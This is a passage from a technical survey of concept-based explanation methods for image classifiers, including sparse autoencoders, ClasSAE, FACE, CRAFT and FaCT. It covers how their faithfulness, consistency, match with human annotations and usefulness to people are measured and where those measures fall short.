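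Prototypes can also reveal problems that affect a whole class. For the class "carton", the most relevant concept in the prototype was a Chinese watermark that covered the images. Another group of training images showed cats in cartons, and the network used features of the cats as evidence for "carton". Many pictures of Windsor ties were low-resolution, so blur became a relevant concept for ties. This explains why a network labelled an unrelated blurry picture "Windsor tie".

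#### Relevance compared with activation

Dreyer and colleagues also compared prototypes based on relevance with prototypes based on activations, which show what an image contains. They removed concepts in the order given by the nearest prototype and measured how much the logit fell. Relevance did better than average activation for all three networks tested, but the difference was fairly small. For a ResNet-18, relevance scored 14.2 and average activation scored 13.1.

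The difference was much larger when the researchers used the prototypes to assign new images to one of eight related classes, such as kinds of cat. With the ResNet-18, relevance gave the right class 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.6% for average activation. However, LRP scores depend on the class whose logit they explain. If the researchers calculated them for each image's predicted class, the scores already contained information about the answer, making the task easier. The removal test is therefore better evidence that relevance describes what drives the classifier's output.

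This method explains an existing classifier without training a new one, but its scores are approximations. A group of similar scores doesn't prove that removing the shared concepts would change the labels.

Dreyer and colleagues used single units of the network as concepts rather than SAE entries. The method allows other concept vectors, but a large dictionary would make the mixture model hard to fit. With 16,384 concepts, each covariance matrix has about 134 million separate values, while an ImageNet class has only about 1,200 training images. An analyst would have to keep only the concepts relevant to the class or assume that concepts vary independently.

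### Comparing what different tasks use

Average contributions can also show which parts of a dictionary a whole task depends on. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an archetypal SAE with 32,000 concept vectors on DINOv2. DINOv2 has no classes of its own, so users add a linear layer, called a head, for each task. These tasks can include classifying images, outlining objects (segmentation) and estimating the distance to each part of the scene (depth).

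If w contains the weights for one output of a head, Fel and colleagues score concept j as:

importance = (average of uⱼ) × (vⱼ·w)

This is the contribution formula for the penultimate layer, averaged over images. It uses weights already in the head, so the analyst doesn't need the extra classifier that Rao and colleagues fitted. One dictionary can therefore explain any linear head on the same activations.

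A concept's average importance depends on which images are included. Suppose the extended stop sign has a coefficient of 5 in 10% of school-bus photographs and 0 in all other images, and each unit adds 2 to the "school bus" logit. Its average coefficient over school-bus images is 0.5, so its importance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Over a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes, its importance is only 0.001. A class-level explanation should therefore average over images of that class.

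Fel and colleagues found that classification used the most of the dictionary, followed by segmentation and then depth estimation. A likely reason is that the classification head has many more outputs. The 100 most important concepts for each task also pointed in more similar directions than random concepts did, so each task seems to use a limited region of activation space.

The tasks depended on different kinds of concepts. Segmentation used concepts for object boundaries, and depth estimation used three groups of visual cues. Classification used some concepts that the team called "Elsewhere" because they are active everywhere except on the object. A location map of such a concept would highlight the background, so an analyst could conclude that the classifier relied on the scenery, even though the concept's pattern depends on where the object is.

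These scores describe what drives a particular head's output to the extent that the reconstruction is accurate. The SAE left almost 12% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the formula doesn't include the effect of this reconstruction error on the head.

### Including the classes in training

All these methods leave the dictionary unchanged, so if the SAE has split a class across many vague concepts, a better ranking can't fix them. *ClasSAE*, a preprint by Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), instead uses labels while the SAE learns its concepts.

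#### The feature-class matrix

ClasSAE learns a matrix M with a row for each concept and a column for each class. An entry close to 1 means the concept belongs to the class, and an entry close to 0 means it doesn't. A concept can belong to several classes, so "wheel" can belong to both "bus" and "tractor".

Without a limit, the SAE could assign every concept to every class. ClasSAE therefore fixes the sum of all entries at 40 times the number of concepts. With 16,384 concepts and 1,000 classes, each concept belongs to 40 classes on average, and each class has about 655 concepts. The split is learned during training, so a general concept may belong to hundreds of classes and a more specific one to a single class.

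The method fills in each row using a smooth version of TopK, which gives each entry a value between 0 and 1 and makes the values add up to the row's budget. Small changes in the scores change these values slightly, which lets training improve the assignments. Ordinary TopK either selects an entry or doesn't, so a small change in the scores usually has no effect and provides no training signal.

#### The agreement loss

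For each image, ClasSAE compares the matrix with the concepts that the SAE has selected. If pᵢ is close to 1 for selected concepts and close to 0 for the others, and n is the number selected, the score of class c is:

s_c = (p₁M₁c + p₂M₂c + … + pₖMₖc) / n

This is approximately the share of the selected concepts that belong to the class. Suppose a school-bus photograph activates "bus windows", "wheel", "yellow" and "road". If the first three belong to "school bus", its score is 3/4. If only "wheel" and "yellow" belong to "taxi", its score is 2/4. The score doesn't depend on the strengths of the coefficients, so one very strong concept can't decide the result alone.

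The agreement loss is low when the correct class scores higher than the others. This loss is added, with a small weight, to the usual reconstruction error. Training can improve the school bus's score by assigning "road" to that class, or by changing the encoder to select another concept instead. In ClasSAE, the classes therefore influence which concepts the SAE uses, which is not possible when labelling a finished dictionary.

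An image gets the highest possible score if all its selected concepts belong to the class, even if the class has hundreds of other concepts that aren't active in that image.

#### Results on ImageNet

Stępień and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 concepts on ImageNet embeddings from a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14). Most of the SAEs used about 380 concepts per image. ClasSAE has three variants, which differ in how they keep the coefficients sparse. The researchers also trained a control using the same method but with randomly shuffled labels, which removes the connection between images and classes.

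The researchers predicted a class by calculating the scores s_c and choosing the highest. Ordinary SAEs have no matrix M, so after training they built one from how often each concept was active in each class. The last two columns of the table come from a test that removes the 20 or 600 concepts most closely linked to a class. The score is high if removing them harms a linear classifier for that class but not the classifiers for other classes.

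| SAE | Variance reconstructed | Accuracy from matrix | Removing 20 concepts | Removing 600 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.450 | 0.051 |
| TopK | 0.970 | 0.611 | 0.423 | 0.067 |
| JumpReLU | 0.986 | 0.678 | 0.102 | 0.281 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.428 | 0.432 |
| ClasSAE, smooth BatchTopK | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.082 | 0.513 |
| ClasSAE, ordinary BatchTopK | 0.910 | 0.789 | 0.064 | 0.517 |
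| ClasSAE, L1 penalty | 0.864 | 0.799 | 0.011 | 0.474 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 0.977 | 0.001 | 0.453 | 0.052 |

With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to chance and reconstruction was slightly better than for BatchTopK. So both the higher accuracy and the worse reconstruction come from the real labels, not from the method's added components.

The accuracy of the unsupervised SAEs ranged from 0.002 to 0.760. The oldest and simplest design, ReLU with an L1 penalty, did best and beat one variant of ClasSAE. Stępień and colleagues suggest that there is a trade-off between accurate reconstruction and separating the classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK and TopK reconstructed almost the same share of the variance but had accuracies of 0.002 and 0.611.

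BatchTopK's 0.002 is more likely due to the matrix built after training and the simple way of reading it than to a lack of class information in its concepts. Its reconstruction keeps 97% of the variance of CLIP's embeddings, and a linear classifier can usually predict ImageNet classes well from those embeddings.

A fairer comparison would train a linear classifier on the coefficients of each SAE. ClasSAE needs no separate classifier because its matrix is trained on the same labels and acts as one. Rao and colleagues reached 79.5% on ImageNet with a linear classifier on concepts from a smaller version of CLIP, about the same as the best ClasSAE variant.

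Labels made the matrix more reliable on new images. Stępień and colleagues compared each learned matrix with one calculated from held-out images. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.85 for ClasSAE, 0.56 for the best unsupervised SAE and 0.02 with shuffled labels.

In the removal test, ClasSAE did best with 600 concepts but poorly with 20, because it spreads a class over many concepts. This may be acceptable for deleting a class from the model's representation, but an analyst who can show only ten or twenty concepts would get a more useful list from the ReLU SAE, which scored 0.428 with 20 concepts.

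#### Labels are not the classifier's reasons

The matrix describes correlation with labels. For a fixed encoder and a simpler version of the loss, Stępień and colleagues prove that the best matrix assigns concept i to class c when this quantity exceeds a threshold:

log [P(concept i is active | class c) / P(concept i is active)]

This is called pointwise mutual information. If a concept is active in 50% of school-bus photographs and 1% of all photographs, the ratio is 50, so the concept is a strong candidate for "school bus". The formula doesn't use a classifier's weights or logits. The proof doesn't exactly cover the experiments, because their loss also compares classes with each other, but that loss depends on labels in the same way.

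This matters if the analyst wants to explain an existing classifier. Suppose a network recognises chain saws mainly by the trees around them and does not use the engine. ClasSAE could still assign both "tree trunk" and "engine" to "chain saw", because both are common in photographs with that label. The matrix would look sensible and hide the network's mistake. The agreement loss could make the mistake harder to find if it causes the SAE to replace a general concept for trees with one for trees near chain saws.

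An analyst could train ClasSAE on a classifier's own activations and replace the labels with the classifier's predicted classes, much as CRAFT selects images by prediction. The matrix would then show which concepts correlate with the classifier's decisions, including its wrong ones. Because a concept can correlate with a decision without causing it, the analyst would also have to remove the assigned concepts and measure the change in the logit.

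## Checking an explanation and recognising its failures

Before relying on an explanation, an analyst can remove concepts and measure the effect on the logit. Other checks test whether the concepts reproduce the prediction, whether each concept responds to a single pattern, whether its name describes that pattern accurately, and whether the explanation helps people predict what the classifier will do. An explanation can pass one check and fail another. For example, a concept that merges "wheel" and "yellow" might reproduce the "school bus" logit exactly without showing that the network represents shape and colour separately.

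### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

To check the explanation for one photograph, the analyst feeds the reconstruction uVᵀ into the upper part of the network and compares the output with the original output. If the label changes, as with the bus labelled "taxi", the listed concepts can't fully account for the prediction, because it also depended on what the reconstruction leaves out.

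In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a ResNet-34 still classified images correctly when its activations were replaced with reconstructions from CRAFT or ICE. They used only images that the network had originally classified correctly, so any mistake had to come from the reconstruction. With CRAFT's reconstructions, the network classified only 40% of the "train" images correctly. For the other 60%, a CRAFT explanation would describe an activation that the network doesn't classify as a train.

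A reconstruction can preserve the predicted label but change the probabilities. For "English springer", the network still gave the correct label with CRAFT's and ICE's reconstructions, but its probabilities differed greatly from the originals. The analyst should therefore compare the probabilities, or the gap between the two highest logits, as well as the label.

#### Fitting the concepts to the predictions

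Bhusal and colleagues propose a version of NMF that includes the classifier's output in its objective. Let p be the class probabilities that the network computes from the real activations and q those from the reconstruction. FACE looks for non-negative matrices U and V that minimise:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q)

The first term is the usual NMF objective. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p:

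KL(p‖q) = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + …

The sum runs over all classes, and λ sets the weight of the second term. If the network originally gives "train" 0.9 and "bus" 0.1, and the reconstruction changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is about 0.23. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

This objective fits FACE's concepts to the network's predictions, including their confidence, and does not use the dataset's class labels.

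The next table gives the average divergence for 25 concepts per class, where lower is better. CelebA is a dataset of faces, and the classes used here were three hair colours and "wearing hat".

| Dataset | Network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| COCO | ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
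| COCO | MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| CelebA | ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

FACE had the lowest divergence in every row, though it was only slightly lower than CRAFT's on ImageNet with ResNet-34. ICE had the lowest reconstruction error in all six cases, but its divergence was higher than CRAFT's in three of them. Low reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether the reconstruction preserves the model's prediction.

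FACE's reconstructions also kept 100% of the labels in the test where CRAFT's kept 40% for "train". This is partly expected, because FACE chooses both the coefficients and the concept vectors to reproduce the predictions. A divergence of 0.22 is also not negligible, since it is about the size of the change from 0.9 to 0.6 in the example.

Bhusal and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that the absolute differences between p and q, added up over all classes, can't exceed √(2 × KL). For a divergence of 0.22, this limit is 0.66, so at most 0.33 of the probability can move from some classes to others. The guarantee covers only the complete reconstruction. It doesn't limit the error after the analyst removes a concept, which is when importance scores are calculated.

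Reproducing the output also doesn't confirm that the concepts are the right ones. If NMF's concepts leave out whatever separates trains from buses, FACE can restore the label by tilting one concept vector slightly towards the weights for "train". The crops that illustrate this vector might still look the same, so the analyst would give it the same name.

For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's main concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the model relies on facial features. That may be true, but a lower divergence doesn't prove it. A more direct test would be to change only the hair colour in the photographs.

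The weight λ needs tuning for each dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, a λ as small as 0.00001 helped, while values of 1,000 or more made the concepts less faithful. On CelebA, faithfulness kept improving up to about 100,000. The method currently works only for convolutional networks, and Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people understand its concepts.

#### Figures for sparse autoencoders

Published figures for SAEs on vision models are usually averages over a whole dataset. In the PatchSAE experiment, for example, the full reconstruction lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 3.4 points. Such an average can hide a class that does as badly as "train" did with CRAFT, so the analyst should repeat the check for the class in question.

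When accuracy falls by 3.4 points, more than 3.4% of the predictions may have changed, because some wrong predictions can become correct while correct ones become wrong. To explain a classifier's behaviour, the reconstruction has to reproduce its mistakes too, so the share of unchanged labels is a better measure than accuracy.

The same problem affects a result in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026). Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that compute a layer's output from earlier activations. Using them to replace the class token in CLIP left accuracy nearly the same or raised it slightly. A rise means that some predictions changed, even if for the better.

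Many papers report the "loss recovered" instead of accuracy. This measure uses the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. It compares the loss when the model uses the reconstruction with the loss when it uses the original activation and the loss when the activation is set to zero. The figures below come from *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) and are for SAEs on the output of one sublayer in each of CLIP's first two layers.

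| Layer | Active concepts per patch | Original loss | Loss with reconstruction | Loss with zeros | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57 | 3.412 | 3.501 | 4.339 | 90.35% |
| Second | 250 | 3.414 | 4.521 | 16.305 | 91.42% |
| Second | 1,479 | 3.415 | 3.477 | 16.309 | 99.52% |

The first two rows have almost the same percentage, but the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.09 in the first layer and by 1.11 in the second. An increase of 1.11 means the probability of the correct answer fell to about a third of what it was. The percentages don't reflect this difference because setting the second layer's output to zero is so harmful that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The last row has a small loss, but it needs nearly 1,500 active concepts for each patch, which is far too many to show anyone.

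The images used for the check also matter. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs on a model that answers questions about pictures. Replacing the activations of the image patches with the SAEs' reconstructions reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing those of the text as well brought it close to chance. The paper suggests this is probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on image captions with simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions. An SAE trained on ordinary photographs could fail similarly on X-rays or drawings.

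FaCT passes this check by design because its later layers receive only the reconstruction. The analyst would instead need to compare FaCT's predictions with those of the network it replaced.

### Removing the most important concepts

If the importance scores are accurate, removing a high-scoring concept should change the prediction. To test this, the analyst removes the top concepts from the photograph's reconstruction and, as a separate control, the same number of other active concepts with similar coefficients. The explanation fails if both removals have about the same effect.

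Ghorbani and colleagues tested concepts by hiding the pixels in the image segments of a class's top five concepts, which overturned more than 80% of the correct predictions. When they showed the classifier only those segments, accuracy was about 80% of its original level.

Hiding pixels has two drawbacks. It produces images unlike any the network saw in training, and hiding a concept that covers a large area can lower accuracy simply because so much of the image is missing. Removing concepts in random order, as Ghorbani and colleagues also did, controls for area only if the random concepts cover a similar amount of the image.

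In another test, they placed examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, rather than hiding anything, and had the network classify the resulting collages. The network labelled more than 80% of the collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, including "zebra", and over 40% for more than half of the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The concepts were therefore often enough for a correct label without the normal arrangement of the object's parts, though the test doesn't show that the network needs them in ordinary photographs.

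#### Why 25 and 16,000 concepts give different curves

A deletion curve plots the logit or accuracy as concepts are removed in order of importance. A steep curve usually counts as a sign of a good explanation, but the steepness also depends on how many concepts contribute to the prediction.

Suppose a per-class concept set and a model-wide dictionary both rank their concepts perfectly by importance, and each reconstruction gives a logit of 10, half of it from wheels. The per-class set has 25 concepts, and its one wheel concept contributes 5. The model-wide dictionary has 16,384 concepts, of which 100 are active, including ten narrow wheel concepts that contribute 0.5 each.

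- If the horizontal axis shows the number of concepts removed, the per-class set looks better. After one removal, its logit is 5, while the dictionary's is still 9.5.
- If the axis shows the percentage of concepts removed, the dictionary looks better. Removing 4% means one concept from the per-class set but 655 from the dictionary, which is enough to delete all 100 active ones.

Neither difference reflects how well the explanations describe the network. The curves can also start at different heights, because the two reconstructions leave out different parts of the activations, and end at different heights, because removing every concept reduces an SAE's reconstruction to its bias and NMF's to zero.

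Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore insist that deletion tests compare importance scores on the same concepts at the same layer. To compare two sets of concepts, an analyst could instead fix the number of concepts each explanation shows, say at ten, and measure how much of the real gap between the top two logits those ten account for. This still compares complete methods, but in terms that matter to the reader of the explanation.

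#### Equal numbers are not always enough

Bhusal and colleagues compared ICE, CRAFT and FACE with 25 concepts each. They deleted concepts and measured the area above the accuracy curve, so a higher score means accuracy fell faster. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, ICE scored 0.484, CRAFT 0.752 and FACE 0.891. When they instead added concepts back to an empty activation, the areas under the curve were much closer, at 0.908, 0.932 and 0.969.

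The deletion score wrongly favours poor reconstructions. If the classifier gets only 40% of the images right from their reconstructions before any concept is removed, the area above the curve is large from the start. This bias can't explain FACE's lead.

Bhusal and colleagues also report the Gini index of the concept importance scores, which is 0 if all concepts matter equally and rises as importance is concentrated in fewer of them. With 25 concepts, the maximum is 0.96, reached when one concept has all the importance. On ImageNet with MobileNetV2, FACE scored 0.947 and CRAFT scored 0.805. At 0.947, the top concept must hold at least 84% of the total importance on average.

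If a single concept accounts for most of the prediction, accuracy will fall quickly whatever that concept represents, so the steeper curve may partly reflect this concentration. Relying on one concept keeps the explanation short, but "fur", with 84% of the importance, might be close to a general "rabbit" direction that merges fur with the ears and nose. Splitting the concept at an earlier layer, as CRAFT does, would be one way to check.

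### Testing whether a concept is consistent

A concept is easier to interpret if it responds to similar patterns in different images. People can judge this by looking at crops, but not for thousands of concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore developed an automatic measure, the C² score, which uses DINOv2 to judge similarity:

1. For each image that activates the concept, they compute DINOv2's features at every position and enlarge them to the resolution of the image.
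2. They average these features, giving more weight to positions where the concept's location map is stronger. The result is a vector E that describes what the concept picked out in that image.
3. They compare the vectors of every pair of images by cosine similarity and add up the results. Pairs in which the concept is more active get more weight.
4. They subtract the score of a random concept, which has a random location map in every image.

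Steps 3 and 4 can be written as follows, where S is the concept's activation in an image, scaled so that the values for all images add up to 1:

consistency = sum of S_I × S_J × cos(E_I, E_J) over all pairs of different images I and J

C² = average consistency of the concepts − consistency of a random concept

#### The role of the random baseline

Step 4 is necessary because images of the same class resemble each other. Random regions from school-bus photographs often contain yellow metal, windows or road, while random regions from all of ImageNet could contain anything. Even a meaningless concept for the school-bus class would therefore seem fairly consistent.

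Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that the random concept's consistency was 0.0005 over the whole dataset but averaged 0.4008 within a single class. Without the correction, a per-class concept would start with an advantage of about 0.4 over one from a model-wide dictionary.

However, subtraction probably overcorrects. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so after subtraction a per-class concept can score at most about 0.6, while a shared concept can score almost 1. Suppose a per-class concept has a consistency of 0.90 and a shared one 0.60. Subtraction gives them scores of 0.50 and 0.60, so the shared concept ranks higher. Dividing each score by the range between chance and perfect consistency would reverse the ranking, giving about 83% for the per-class concept and 60% for the shared one.

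#### The scores and their limits

In the last block of a B-cos ResNet-50, the score was 0.09 for the network's own channels and 0.37 for FaCT's concepts. In the third block of a DenseNet-121, the scores were 0.11 and 0.39. The problem with the range doesn't affect these comparisons, since both channels and concepts apply to all classes.

FaCT's concepts were also more consistent than CRAFT's, but this comparison is harder to interpret. CRAFT was applied to a standard ResNet-50 with 16 concepts per class, while FaCT was a B-cos network with 16,384 shared concepts. The location maps also differed, because CRAFT's were enlarged from a coarse grid of coefficients. A blurred map mixes neighbouring objects into E even if the concept is precise.

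The score agrees reasonably well with human judgement. In a study with 38 participants, each person's ratings of late-layer concepts correlated positively with the score. The correlation was above 0.4 for 33 participants and above 0.7 for 20.

A concept can score well and still be flawed. The merged concept for yellow wheels would score well because it would pick out much the same thing in every school-bus photograph. A consistent concept may also have no effect on the logit, or it may disappear when the analyst retrains the SAE with another seed, a problem that NMF and k-means have to a lesser degree. Because the score uses DINOv2 to measure similarity, it could also be low for a pattern that the classifier treats as one thing but DINOv2 doesn't.

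### Comparing concepts with human annotations

Consistency doesn't show whether a concept corresponds to anything people have a word for. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a 2026 benchmark by Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, tests this with two datasets in which people have marked what each image contains. CUB has bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as "striped belly", and COCO has everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object.

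Klotz and colleagues trained four types of SAE on image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, with 128 to 4,096 concept vectors. For each attribute, they used the F1 score to find the concept whose activating images best matched the images annotated with that attribute.

The method also allows up to three concepts to represent one attribute together. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. One concept is active in 50 of them, another is active in the other 50, and neither is active in any other photograph. Each concept alone has an F1 score of 0.67, but the pair has a score of 1. The method adds concepts one at a time, choosing each to cover images the previous ones missed. These combinations consistently matched the annotations better than single concepts did, which confirms that SAEs often spread one human concept over several vectors.

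A larger dictionary is more likely to contain concepts that match an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtracted from each SAE's score the score of an SAE of the same size with random weights. Even the best SAEs scored well below a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings with the attribute annotations, so the embeddings contained attribute information that no small group of concepts captured.

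#### Changing one attribute at a time

A concept can match an attribute by accident. If most spotted birds in the dataset sit on branches, a "branch" concept will match the attribute "spotted breast". To detect this, Klotz and colleagues edited one attribute in a photograph with an image generator and left the rest unchanged. They made 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which the edit removes an object.

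Their TAPAScore measures whether the matched concepts respond to the edit. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, the "spotted" concept should switch on (+1) and the "solid" concept should switch off (−1). The score subtracts the second number from the first and averages over all pairs, so it is 2 if every edit has the expected effect. For the scenes, where objects only disappear, the maximum is 1. The branch concept would score about 0, because the edit leaves the branch in place.

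The two measures gave different results for large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On the scene images, the response declined at larger sizes for three of the four SAE types. Klotz and colleagues conclude that dictionaries of moderate size are the most interpretable.

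This conclusion may not apply to every large dictionary. Each attribute could match at most three concepts, so if a larger dictionary splits "spotted breast" into ten, seven don't count. Most of the SAEs also used a K of 32 at every dictionary size, and Peng and colleagues' text experiments suggest that too small a K causes splitting. CUB has only about 12,000 photographs, which is little data for 4,096 concepts. The edits are also imperfect. In a blind review, people rejected about 10% of the bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

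#### Checking the measures themselves

Klotz and colleagues also tested whether several interpretability measures fall when the SAE has random weights. Their own two measures fell clearly. MS, a score based on how similar a concept's most activating images are, hardly changed on either dataset. Another common measure, which compares the neighbourhoods of embeddings before and after the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

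MS resembles the C² score, although C² adds location maps and a random baseline. That baseline uses random maps rather than an untrained dictionary, so repeating this test for C² would be useful.

#### What the annotations leave out

A concept without a matching annotation may still be a good one. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found clear concepts for helmets, ship masts and minivan windows, which a widely used set of part annotations doesn't include. A match also gives no information about a classifier's decisions, because the benchmark uses embeddings without a class score.

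Editing a single photograph can test both a concept's name and its importance score. If, according to an explanation, the stop sign on a school bus raised the "school bus" logit, the analyst can edit the sign out and check whether the coefficient of the "stop sign" concept and the logit both fall. If the coefficient stays the same, the concept has the wrong name. If the coefficient falls but the logit stays the same, the importance score is probably wrong, or other evidence has already saturated the logit.

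### Testing explanations on people

Human studies have asked two quite different things: whether people understand the concepts, and whether the concepts help them understand the model.

#### Recognising and naming concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants groups of six images, five from one concept and one intruder. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. ACE's concepts were therefore about as coherent as hand-labelled ones, but the test was too easy to reveal small differences. Participants in CRAFT's intruder test, where the odd crop came from the same class as the others, did much worse. The two tests used different images and questions, so the lower scores don't mean that CRAFT's concepts are less coherent.

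In a second task, participants saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept as the more meaningful group 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word, and on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. In one example, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The name in an explanation can therefore be narrower or broader than what another reader would see in the same images.

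In FaCT's user study, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed 38 participants the ten images that activated a concept most strongly and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how interpretable and consistent the concept was. The concepts came from an early and a late layer of a DenseNet-121, and at both layers participants rated them far higher than the network's individual channels.

To test whether location maps help, different groups of raters saw the same concept with and without them. The maps raised ratings by about 0.5 points for early-layer concepts, and by 2.5 points for a concept that responded to upward curves. Part of this gain may be regression to the mean, because the analysis focused on concepts with an average rating of 2.5 or less without maps. Some of those had low ratings by chance and would tend to get higher ratings from any new group of raters.

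The baseline was also easy to beat, since individual channels often respond to several unrelated things. Participants did not rate CRAFT's concepts, and a high rating shows only that people felt they understood a concept.

*ConEx* (2026) uses a task that is closer to reading an explanation of one image. Its 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates of the same class, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The task tests whether a reader can match a highlighted region to the right concept, but not whether the concept influenced the classifier's label.

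#### Predicting what the model will do

The utility study in the CRAFT paper is a stricter test because participants had to predict the model's labels for new images. Fel and colleagues compared CRAFT to heatmaps, ACE, and a version of CRAFT without location maps. A score of 1 again means the explanations did not help.

| Task | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT without maps | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
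| Husky or wolf | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Fossil leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

CRAFT did better than ACE on all three tasks, even without maps. The maps made a clear difference only for huskies and wolves. A control group scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks, so differences of a few hundredths probably mean little.

For huskies and wolves, participants correctly predicted the model's output 94% of the time with CRAFT and 62% without explanations. For the foxes, they were right 52% of the time with CRAFT, 47% with ACE and 60% without explanations. Accuracy with both concept methods was therefore close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

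Clear concepts can make readers confident in a rule that the model doesn't follow, so relying on the tests of recognition is risky. ACE's concepts were almost perfectly coherent in the intruder test, but in the fox task, people who used ACE predicted the classifier's outputs less accurately than people who had no explanation.

None of these studies tests whether SAE explanations of single predictions help people predict a classifier's output. FaCT's participants rated concepts without seeing how much each one contributed to a label. A shared dictionary might help with the foxes, because readers could see which concepts count towards one species rather than the other, but this remains untested.

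### Whether scope alone makes a difference

None of the studies discussed here compares per-class concepts with model-wide ones while keeping the network, layer and extraction method the same. FACE, ICE and CRAFT use per-class sets, and the annotation benchmark uses only model-wide dictionaries. The comparison between FaCT and CRAFT includes both kinds, but it also changes the network, the extraction method, the number of concepts and the location maps, so its result can't be credited to sharing concepts between classes.

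Existing methods allow a fair test of per-class and shared concepts. Researchers could run NMF on the activations from the last block of one ResNet50, separately for each class and once across all of ImageNet, using the same crops and concept scoring method for both versions. The two versions can't match in both the total number of concepts and the number per class, so researchers would need to try several sizes of the shared set. They could then show participants ten concepts per photograph from each version and measure how well people predict the network's labels, starting with the two foxes.
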